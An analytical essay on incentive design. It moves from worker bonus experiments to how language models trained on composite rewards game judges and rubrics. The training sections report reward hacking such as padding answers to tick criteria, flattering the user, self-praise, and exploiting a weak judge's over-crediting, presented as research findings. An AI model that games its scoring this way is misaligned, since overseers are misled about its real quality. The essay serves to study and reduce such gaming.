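Each session began with normal work, usually for a day. Half of the workers then received a letter offering a bonus for every item above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The next day the groups swapped conditions. The target averaged 24 percent above normal output, and bonuses came to about 40 percent of base pay.

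Workers produced 16.2 percent more per hour with the bonus than with encouragement alone, and by the main estimate their defect rate was 72.4 percent higher. The size of the increase in defects is less certain than its direction. The estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate, and about a quarter of the hourly records showed no defects. The researchers therefore added a tiny number to every rate before taking logarithms, which makes a single defect in an otherwise perfect hour count as an enormous increase. The simple average of the defect rate rose less, from 1.2 to 1.6 percent, and that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

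On those averages, a worker who used to make 100 items with 1.2 defects would make 116 items with about 1.9. If each item can have at most one defect, the bonus does net harm only if a defect costs more than about 25 times what an item is worth, before counting the cost of the bonus. A faulty clock probably doesn't cost that much, but an unauthorised payment by an AI assistant could.

In the three firms that paid an hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29 percent and the defect rate by 97 percent. In the two that already paid by the piece, output rose by 3.7 percent and defects didn't change significantly. In the published version of the paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also find a significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage. Workers on piece rates may already have been close to their limit, with little effort left to shift to output. But the firms also differed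 in their products and tasks, so the experiment can't prove that the pay system caused the difference. If it did, a capability bonus would probably change behaviour more at a laboratory that pays flat salaries than at one that already pays heavily for results.

The encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9 percent compared with normal work, and the regressions show no increase in defects. These workers had some slack, so they could put more effort into output without putting less into quality. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model rules this out by giving the researcher a fixed budget of effort.

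### When quality doesn't fall

Most earlier studies found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues think this is because workers in those studies knew that their employer could see the quality of their work, even if quality didn't affect their pay. In one of the same factories, Hossain and List had tested a quantity bonus on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. In Lazear's study of a company that paid workers for each car windshield they fitted, the workers had to replace badly fitted ones at their own cost.

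Chetty, Saez and Sandor studied work closer to research by paying referees of the *Journal of Public Economics* to submit their reports before a deadline. Reports arrived much faster, and the quality of the recommendations to the editor, who knew the referees' names, didn't change. The reports to authors, who didn't know the referees' names, became slightly shorter.

These results suggest an inexpensive way to protect work that is hard to include in a bonus. Hong and colleagues recommend that employers at least observe performance on unrewarded tasks, and perhaps publicise it. A laboratory could publish every team's safety results internally without tying bonuses to them. This would only help with problems that someone can see, and publicity can itself lead to gaming. Ederer and colleagues cite evidence that published report cards encouraged American hospitals and doctors to avoid sick patients.

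Some findings are harder to reconcile with effort substitution. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment by Al-Ubaydli and others in which workers on piece rates produced better work than workers on a flat wage. In another experiment, Kim and Slonim found that people who received a generous flat wage for entering data became more accurate but not faster. Performance pay for teachers in Kenya and India improved the results it rewarded without harming other results. Gratitude for generous pay may explain the data-entry result. Holmström and Milgrom's model does not include gratitude, though it does allow people to do some work without a bonus. Several of these studies involved temporary workers, who may respond differently from people with a long career at one employer.

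### Discretionary bonuses in the laboratory

If a formula can cover only part of the work, an employer can promise to judge the whole of it afterwards. Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, tested this with students in Munich. In each of ten rounds, an "employer" offered a contract to a "worker", who chose an effort from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks. The employer's gain before wages was

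10 × effort on task one × effort on task two

so neglecting either task was expensive. Twelve units of effort produce 360 tokens if the worker splits them evenly, but 270 if the worker puts nine into one task and three into the other.

The employer could choose between two contracts. One paid a base wage plus a fixed amount for each unit of effort on the first task. The other offered a base wage and a bonus that the employer could withhold. The players were anonymous and never met the same partner twice, so selfish employers had no reason to pay the bonus, and workers who expected no bonus had no reason to make an effort.

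Employers chose the discretionary bonus in 267 of 330 offers. Under the formula, workers put an average effort of 8.95 into the first task and 2.75 into the second. Under the discretionary bonus, they put in about the same total effort but divided it almost equally. Employers earned an average of 237 tokens with the discretionary bonus and 67 with the formula, and workers also did better with the discretionary bonus. Employers paid larger bonuses for higher total effort and smaller ones when a worker had favoured one task.

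Results varied widely around the averages. A quarter of the workers under discretionary contracts made the minimum effort on both tasks, while a third chose 9 or 10 on both. Of the 175 who put in at least ten units in total, 45 received no bonus. AI researchers facing that risk would want higher pay or evidence that their manager keeps promises. The experiment deliberately excluded repeated dealings, which would give a manager more reason to keep them.

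The employer in this experiment could see both efforts exactly, and the second task was missing from the formula only because no court could verify it. This is a reasonable model of work such as clear documentation or helping colleagues, which a competent manager can recognise but would struggle to put in a contract. It fits poorly with safety work whose value appears only if something goes wrong, because even a manager who wants to be fair can't reward that work without being able to tell whether the team has done it.

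### Five targets in a public agency

In 2002, Jobcentre Plus, the British government agency that finds work for unemployed people and administers their benefits, introduced a bonus in 17 of its 90 districts to reward both quantity and quality. *Incentives in the Public Sector* (Burgess, Propper and colleagues, 2017) compared offices in those districts with similar offices elsewhere.

The scheme had five targets: a weighted count of people placed in jobs, service to jobseekers, service to employers, other office functions, and errors and fraud in benefit payments. Staff earned a bonus only if their district met at least two targets, and the bonus rose with each additional target met. The bonus for meeting all five was about 8 percent of average pay.

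On average, the scheme had no significant effect on job placements. One likely reason is that the bonus depended on the performance of whole districts, which employed between 264 and 1,535 people. In a district of 1,000, an employee who finds jobs for 10 percent more clients raises the district's total by about 0.01 percent. The scheme seemed to work in offices with fewer than 12 front-line staff, where colleagues could more easily see who was working hard. An earlier version of the paper (Burgess, Propper and colleagues, 2012) reported a negative response in large teams, but the final version describes the effect in large offices as negligible.

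The result for small offices is fragile. It lost statistical significance when the researchers left out offices that changed to a new structure during the year, about half of those in the scheme. They also had no comparable figures from the year before, so they couldn't check whether the small offices had already been performing better.

Evidence from shops supports the idea that team bonuses work better in small groups. *Team Incentives and Performance*, by Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, reports a field experiment in a chain of 193 shops with 1,300 employees, or about seven per shop. A team bonus for exceeding sales targets raised sales and customer visits by around 3 percent. A laboratory that wants its airline team to respond to a bonus should therefore probably base it on that team's results rather than the whole company's.

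Quality at Jobcentre Plus didn't change significantly. Burgess and colleagues suggest that the quality targets may have prevented the decline that often follows a bonus for quantity alone. But placements hardly rose on average, so there was little extra effort on quantity that could have reduced quality. Quality was also measured by district, which left only about 90 observations, so the study could have missed a modest fall.

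How targets are set and measured also matters. All 17 districts met the target for service to jobseekers, so that target may have been set too low to change how staff worked. The fraud and error target combined all 17 districts into one score, and the agency reported progress only well after the scheme had ended, so staff could not see how their own work affected the score while they still had time to improve it. A safety target that depends on incidents reported the following year would have the same weakness.

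Another study of the agency, *Can Helping the Sick Hurt the Able*, examined the weights given to different job placements. Under a wider reform, staff earned about three times as many points for helping a disabled person into work as for helping someone who had been unemployed for a short time, and the points affected pay and promotion. The results fit a model in which better information helped both groups, while the points drew effort towards disabled people and away from the unemployed. The reform changed information and incentives together, so the effect of the weights is hard to isolate.

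In the short run, the reform had a negative effect on both groups because it disrupted the agency's work. The study estimates that the reform's benefits took about six years to exceed its costs. A designer who changes weights often to find the best ones may therefore be misled, since the first results after a change may mostly reflect disruption.

### Human judgement in place of fixed weights

Participants who know the weights can look for the easiest way to raise their total score. The magazine U.S. News used to rank American law schools by a published weighted sum, with 40 percent for reputation, 25 for selectivity, 20 for graduates' employment and 15 for faculty resources. According to Ederer and colleagues, schools cut their full-time enrolment to raise their students' median test scores and grades, and created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

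A manager who judges the whole record could ignore such tricks. A large retail bank tried this approach with a balanced scorecard, a report that combines financial results with measures such as customer satisfaction. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) studied the bank's bonus plan over several years. According to a summary of their findings by the accounting professor James R. Martin, supervisors could add factors that weren't on the scorecard, ignore measures that were, and change their criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

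Supervisors gave more weight to financial measures than to the rest, and more to measures with targets than to those without. They didn't consistently favour the nonfinancial measures that were better at predicting financial results. *Performance Measure Congruity* points out that the scorecard's inventors, Kaplan and Norton, had intended something more balanced. The field study shows that managers who are left to set the weights may go back to relying mainly on the most familiar numbers, which in an AI laboratory would probably be capability scores. It covers one bank and has no comparison group, so it can't show that a fixed formula would have worked better.

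Marlys Lipe and Steven Salterio found a related bias in an experiment published in 2000. They asked business students to evaluate the managers of two divisions of a clothing company. Some measures applied to both divisions and others to only one. The students' ratings followed the shared measures, and results on the others had no detectable effect. Shared measures make comparison easier, but the most informative test of a particular product is often one designed for it. A head of research who compares the airline team with a coding team may rely on a general benchmark used for both and pay little attention to a test for unauthorised refunds.

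Managers may not know which measures they are using. Rich (2007), in *Interpreting the balanced scorecard*, found that managers apply their own weights when given none, and are unlikely to use every available measure. Their decisions didn't always reflect the factors they had initially called important. A laboratory that relies on managers' judgement could check which measures they use by comparing past bonuses with past scores. If teams with good safety results earned no more than others with similar capability, managers' actual weight on safety was close to zero.

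Satisfaction with a scorecard is weak evidence that it improves performance. In *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms*, Ittner, Larcker and Randall (2003) found that firms with scorecards were more satisfied with their measurement systems than firms without them, but their economic performance barely differed.

Better information can still improve judgement. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment by Manthei and Sliwka in which a retail bank introduced objective performance measures in some of its branches, and profits rose. Gibbons and Kaplan argue that firms can use formal measures to inform managers' decisions without putting those measures into a pay formula. An AI laboratory could, for example, give managers all the safety results and ask them to explain in writing how each one affected a bonus. This would make it harder for managers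 to ignore a measure or change the criteria without telling anyone.

### Rewards for research and exploration

Teaching and research compete for university professors' time. Marta De Philippis studied professors at Bocconi University in Milan after it greatly strengthened its rewards for research (*Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, 2021). They did more research and their teaching got worse, as the multitask model predicts. This is probably the most direct evidence here that researchers respond like the factory workers, even though most professors presumably care about teaching. The study covers one university, and teaching is easier to separate from research than safety is from capability.

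Stronger rewards for research don't necessarily produce better research. A 2011 study by Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan compared countries' submissions to the journal *Science* and found that cash bonuses increased submissions but not acceptances. Scientists may have submitted more papers because submitting took little effort and could earn them a large bonus. Journals then had to review more papers without getting more good ones. An AI laboratory that offers a large bonus for passing a safety review could similarly receive many weak applications unless each attempt requires the team to give something up.

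The timing of rewards also affects how people search for new ideas. The lemonade-stand trial mentioned earlier replicates Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, published in 2013. In the original, participants ran the stand for 20 rounds. They started with a reasonably profitable strategy but could improve on it by experimenting with the location, recipe and price. One group received a fixed wage, another received half of the profits from every round, and a third received half of the profits from the last ten rounds only. By the final round, about 60 percent of the fixed-wage group had chosen the best location, compared with 40 percent of the group paid from every round's profits and 80 percent of the group paid only from the last ten.

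Under ordinary performance pay, a failed experiment reduced that round's income. The delayed reward removed this cost but still gave people a reason to find something good. Flat pay also protected people from early failure but didn't reward later success, so the delayed reward did better. The threat of dismissal for poor early results discouraged exploration even when the pay favoured it. The task lasted less than a day and had one clear measure of success, so it can't show how delayed rewards would affect unmeasured safety work.

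In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso found a similar pattern among working scientists. They compared life scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute funds people rather than specific projects, usually for five years, and tolerates early failure. The NIH gave shorter grants, tied them more closely to the proposed project and was less tolerant of failure. The institute's scientists published an estimated 39 percent more papers and almost twice as many of the most highly cited ones. They also moved into new topics more often and produced more papers that attracted little attention, as would be expected if they took more risks.

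This fits Gross and Bergstrom's argument that rewarding only visible results discourages risky projects, but the comparison wasn't a randomised experiment. The institute chose scientists it considered exceptionally promising. The researchers adjusted for past achievement but couldn't observe everything the selection panel saw. The institute also provided generous funding, prestige and detailed feedback, so the longer horizon may account for only part of the difference.

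More recent evidence suggests that the length of a grant may matter less on its own. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham asked American academics how hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths would affect their work. Longer grants made respondents more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, and the effects of grant design were generally small. This was a survey, and people may behave differently with real money. The tenure result makes sense, though, because a five-year grant offers little protection to someone who could lose their job after two years.

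A laboratory that wants ambitious safety research would therefore need to protect people's jobs and compute as well as extend the deadline. It would also need a way to judge the work at the end. Azoulay and his colleagues used citations, which measure influence on other scientists but are weak evidence of whether a system is safe. A project to make one model safer may be obsolete before its five-year review. A long horizon is better suited to work that should apply to many models, such as methods for detecting deception or testing for rare failures.

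## Training experiments: AI models rewarded on several scores at once

Hong and colleagues had to hire secret inspectors to see how a bonus affected unrewarded work. Such effects are much easier to measure in AI models. A designer can train copies of one language model on the same questions, reward each copy with a different weighted sum of scores, and then test every copy on qualities that the reward left out. The weights are exact, the copies start out identical, and repeated runs show how much of a difference is due to chance. The models in most of these experiments answer medical or scientific questions and don't conduct research, so the results show how a composite reward affects behaviour, not how much a laboratory would gain from one.

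### How a training reward differs from pay

Most of the recent experiments use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, usually 8 or 16, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A model in training earns no wage and isn't risk averse in the usual sense. Training raises its average reward, and nobody has to compensate it for uncertainty, so noise in the scores only slows learning. The model is limited by how hard a behaviour is to find, rather than by the effort the behaviour takes. Training can quickly make an occasional behaviour common, but it can't reinforce something the model never does.

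The formula also rules out contract theory's main remedy for a missing measure, which is to lower the weights on the others. Halving every weight halves both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the training doesn't change. A designer who wants a weaker incentive has to stop training earlier or penalize the model for moving away from its original version. Flat pay corresponds to no training, because identical rewards make the top of the fraction zero.

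### A proxy score that rises while quality falls

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when training continues for too long (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). They worked with reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

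The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model has moved from the original. The gain in gold score was close to

- d(α − βd) when the designer picked the best of n answers by proxy score
- d(α − β ln d) when the designer used reinforcement learning

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies did better. A penalty on distance from the original model didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early.

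In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and Eisenstein and colleagues showed that combining several reward models reduces gaming but doesn't eliminate it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-judge design with language models as judges. Every 20 steps, an 8-billion-parameter model was graded by both the cheap judge that supplied its reward and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge would shift all of its scores by the same amount, so it couldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rose.

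### Limits in place of fixed weights

Gao and colleagues studied a single score, while Ted Moskovitz and colleagues studied the sum of two in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They trained a small dialogue model on one score for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent, and judged quality by separate metrics. Quality was best at a particular level of each score, and the best level for one depended on the other because the two were correlated. A designer therefore can't reliably find the right limits by testing each score separately.

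One experiment replaced the fixed weights with constraints. Training raises a score's weight while the score is below its limit and lowers the weight once the score reaches it. This stops the model from pushing a score past the point where it is useful, but the designer needs an independent measure of quality to find the limits.

*Safe RLHF*, published the same year by Josef Dai and colleagues, put a limit on harm. Human raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained one model to score each. They then trained a language model to maximise

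average helpfulness − λ × average harm

where λ rises while average harm is above the limit and falls when it is below. At any moment this is still a weighted sum, but the designer chooses an acceptable level of harm instead of guessing a weight. In comparisons with fixed penalties, small ones left too much harm and large ones cost too much helpfulness. After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on test questions had fallen from about 53 to about 2.5 percent. Each round also added new training data, so the constraint doesn't deserve all the credit.

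Because the limit applies to an average, harmless answers can offset a harmful one. Suppose positive scores mean harm and the limit is zero. A model with 99 answers at −0.1 and one at +9 has an average just below zero, so it passes. More recent schemes often apply the limit to each answer separately, as a veto.

### Transforming scores before adding them

Zihao Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the sum but changed what goes into it, in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. Each score passes through

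ln σ(score − reference), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

before the designer adds the results. The reference marks an acceptable answer. Well above it the curve is almost flat, so further gains earn next to nothing. Wang and colleagues trained models to be both helpful and harmless, and the transformed sum gave better results than the plain one.

Suppose two versions of the airline assistant each have a capability score and a safety score between 0 and 1. The reference for both measures is 0.5, and the designer divides the difference between each score and 0.5 by 0.1 before applying the formula.

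| Version | Capability, safety | Plain sum | Transformed capability | Transformed safety | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.40 | 1.38 | −0.01 | −1.31 | −1.32 |
| B | 0.68, 0.68 | 1.36 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.31 |

A has the higher plain sum, but B has the higher transformed sum by a wide margin. A transformed score can never exceed zero, so no improvement in capability could raise A's transformed sum above −1.31. If σ is the probability that a version is good enough on one measure, and the two measures are independent, the transformed sum is the logarithm of the probability that the version is good enough on both. That probability is 27 percent for A and 74 percent for B.

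The protection is weaker for poor answers. For scores well below the reference, the curve is nearly straight, so the model can trade one score for another almost as freely as under a plain sum.

### Rubrics as rewards

Since 2025, much of this work has moved to rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using a reference answer. The model also labelled each criterion, and the researchers gave each label a weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets, so an answer that misses an essential criterion can make up the loss by meeting one important criterion and one optional one.

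They compared this sum with a second scheme, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. The overall rating did slightly better, and they found fixed weights hard to tune. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, a model trained with the overall rating scored 35.9 percent. Models trained without a rubric scored 31.7 percent when the judge compared answers with a reference answer and 23.9 percent when it had no reference answer. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8 percent, and rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer gave 32.0 percent. A generic list of criteria applied to every question did worse than rubrics tailored to each one.

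GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the HealthBench test, so some of the gain may come from learning to suit that particular grader. Scores on a multiple-choice science test also rose, by up to 7 percent in relative terms, and this smaller gain is harder to explain that way.

Other researchers have tried to make the rubrics themselves more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes merging checklists from several models, keeping only the items that appear in most of them, and checking that the reference answer passes every essential item. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that when a program can check the answers to some questions, combining rubric rewards with rewards from those checks has worked better than using either alone.

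### Gaming the judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, later measured how much of a rubric score comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained the same model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. Every 25 training steps, they used three of the best available models to check whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit.

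With the weak judge, all three rejected 39 percent of new credits on medical questions early in training and 65 percent by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63 to 75 percent. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. Using the stronger judge therefore removes a lot of the gaming, but far from all of it.

The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36 percent of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related topic in place of the precise claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. A designer could remove the first kind of mistake by splitting "A and B" into two criteria, but the total score would then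 reward A alone, as the judge had been doing by mistake.

Designers can also fit the rubric to known outcomes. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a judge's rubric, keeping versions whose verdicts better matched the known outcomes. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the judge passed 17.3 percent of failed attempts with a generic rubric and 11.5 percent with the new one. That is a reduction of a third, though they describe it as roughly half, and it comes from only three attempts. Nobody trained a model against the new rubric, so it may be no harder to game than the generic one.

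### Gaming the rubric

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. After training a model with the strong judge on medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare its answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

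The content of the rubrics suggests why. Criteria that ask for something to be present carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and the share that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent. Criteria that ask for accuracy or for something to be absent carried only 8.6 percent of the weight, and the share met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Listing facts that an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The shift in success rates is the effort substitution that the multitask model predicts, and Wang and Huang's distortion index would rank the unmeasured qualities last. The evidence is correlational, though, because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once and didn't test a rubric with more criteria about what to avoid.

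### Making criteria count only together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that adding up the criteria causes the damage. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble those in the reward. Appropriateness is its score on criteria that came from practising clinicians and were not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. The table gives averages over three runs.

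| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Rewarding models on a weighted sum of the scores halved their appropriateness score while their coverage score rose. One trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters. It failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that question, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in text.

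The researchers could see the problem before any training by editing the original model's answers. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Grouping criteria changes how much each improvement adds to the score. Suppose a group has four criteria of equal weight. The model meets three easy ones 90 percent of the time and the crucial one 10 percent of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, improving any of them by one percentage point adds 0.25 points to the group's expected score. If the group counts only when all four are met, a one-point improvement adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73 points on the crucial criterion and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08 on an easy one. This all-or-nothing rule applies the bonus for joint success from MacDonald and Marx's theory to a checklist.

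All-or-nothing credit has the same drawback as a gate. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one large group, about two thirds of the sets of answers got identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. Coverage fell to 33.5, although appropriateness was as good as with several groups. Partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The benefit therefore seems to come from having the judge score criteria together instead of one at a time, and a strict "all must hold" rule may not be necessary.

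Changing how the criteria combine recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, or nearly 40 percent with the rewritten groups. Missing criteria, the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues give, could explain much of the rest. The group scores are still added together, and the model kept writing long answers to satisfy more groups. In science, grouping the original criteria or rating them together recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points even with the plain weighted sum.

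Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem makes assumptions about effort and returns that poorly fit criteria an answer either meets or misses, so the weighted sum's failure in medicine doesn't contradict it. Testing one alternative set of weights also can't show that every set would fail.

Training the model to imitate good answers included in the data was simpler and worked better in medicine than any of these rewards. Appropriateness reached 66.3, and the overall HealthBench score was 35.1, against 34.7 for the rewritten groups. But imitation damaged other skills. The model's score on a hard science test fell by 5.1 points, and a larger model's fell by 12.

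### Vetoes and saturation

Under a veto, one serious failure cancels all other credit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues added a veto after their model began to game individual criteria. They examined answers with unusually high rewards, looked for recurring tricks, and gave zero to any answer that opened by praising the user's question or contained self-praise. They say this allowed longer and more stable training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length as typical tricks, and introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a judge to study how such gaming starts.

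Huang and colleagues also use saturation, which reduces the reward for further gains on a criterion once its score passes a threshold, much like Wang and colleagues' transform. Their full system used more than 10,000 rubrics and raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on seven writing, emotional-intelligence and instruction-following tests from 65.3 to 70.5. Because this gain comes from the full system, we can't tell from it how much the veto or the saturation contributed.

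The researchers' clearest evidence of effort substitution comes from training on one kind of rubric at a time. A model rewarded only for creativity and empathy lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following tests. A model rewarded only for following instructions lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. The researchers expected a single combined run to make the conflict worse, so they trained on instructions first and added the creative tasks later. The final model lost 1.9 points on one instruction-following test but gained on two others.

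More recent designs build similar rules into the rubric. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the final answer and the other criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of how the criteria depend on each other, so an answer earns less for a later step if it missed an earlier one. Both designs can prevent only the failures that somebody has written down. The model also learns nothing from a veto that applies to every answer in a group, for the same reason as with the single large group.

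### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried something close to an opaque scheme. At each training step, they left out a new random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria for each question and scored all the answers in a group on the rest.

In theory, this should do little to a model trained on average reward, and Yang and colleagues prove as much for their own method. Before the reward is standardised, dropping a fraction f of the criteria multiplies an answer's expected advantage over its group by 1 − f, and the standardisation removes that factor. What remains is noise, with variance

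f(1 − f) × sum of (weight × advantage on that criterion)²

Suppose one answer beats its group by 4 points on a single criterion and another beats it by 1 point on each of four. If half of the criteria are dropped at random, both have an expected advantage of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The model should therefore be slower to learn tricks that satisfy a single criterion than to learn broad improvements. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

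In the larger model, dropping half of the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science. Dropping 60 percent was slightly worse than dropping none. A method that shifts weight towards the criteria on which answers differ most did worse than the plain sum, at 27.0 percent on medical questions, perhaps because the model was learning to game those criteria.

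Dropping criteria at random has less effect when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria set the same requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, all three disappear only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes the requirement half the time, and this improved results further.

These gains matter less if the designer can stop training when performance peaks. The peak scores with and without dropout were almost equal on medical questions (31.5 and 31.2 percent) and close on science (69.8 and 67.5 percent). Stopping the science run without dropout at its peak would have given a score about 14 points higher than training with dropout to the end.

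### Knowing when to stop

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict when further optimization will start to do harm, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimization set by principle. The experiments support the first claim, since harm began at different points. In Yang and colleagues' runs the peak came after 200 to 240 steps, but in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 steps.

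Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for detecting the peak in the panel's score during training without an outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and then compare the probability of the model writing those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or very close to it.

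Once the peak has passed, the designer can go back to a saved copy of the model, which isn't possible with a team that has learned to game its bonus. But the independent measure has to stay out of the reward. If the designer trains hundreds of versions and keeps the one that the stronger judge scores highest, this is best-of-n selection on that judge's score, and Gao and colleagues' first curve applies to that judge too.

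## AI systems that do research and are scored on it

Most research agents repeatedly propose a change, run an experiment and receive a score, and the designer keeps the highest-scoring version. This is the same best-of-n selection, applied to research methods instead of answers.

The designer gives the agent a written brief, tools, and a budget of time and compute, and a program or panel scores the result. The agent isn't paid, and unless the designer also trains it on the results, its parameters don't change, so the score affects its work only because the designer told it in the brief to raise the score.

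Scores for AI research systems suffer from noise, distortion and gaming, just as measures of human work do. Much of the noise comes from small test sets and chance differences between training runs of the same method. An agent may try 150 methods in two days, so these faults have many more chances to affect the result than they do when a person's work is scored once a year for a bonus.

### Several safety scores, multiplied

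*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the largest study of agents rewarded on several safety measures at once. In this Anthropic study, agents running on the company's own Claude Opus 4.8 model looked for training methods to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard.

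Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each one, the evaluator computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agent's reward was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the root of their product. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the reward is zero. In one restricted run on flattery, the best method closed 41 percent of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.5 percent on another, and its reward was 6 percent. An ordinary average of the three benchmarks would have been at least 14 percent. The same product rule favoured the balanced airline design earlier, because it makes progress on the weakest measure worth the most.

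The agents raised the reward on all ten faults. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and then grades them, showed improvement in almost every case.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise after seeing a score. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest measured score would be about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above their true score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

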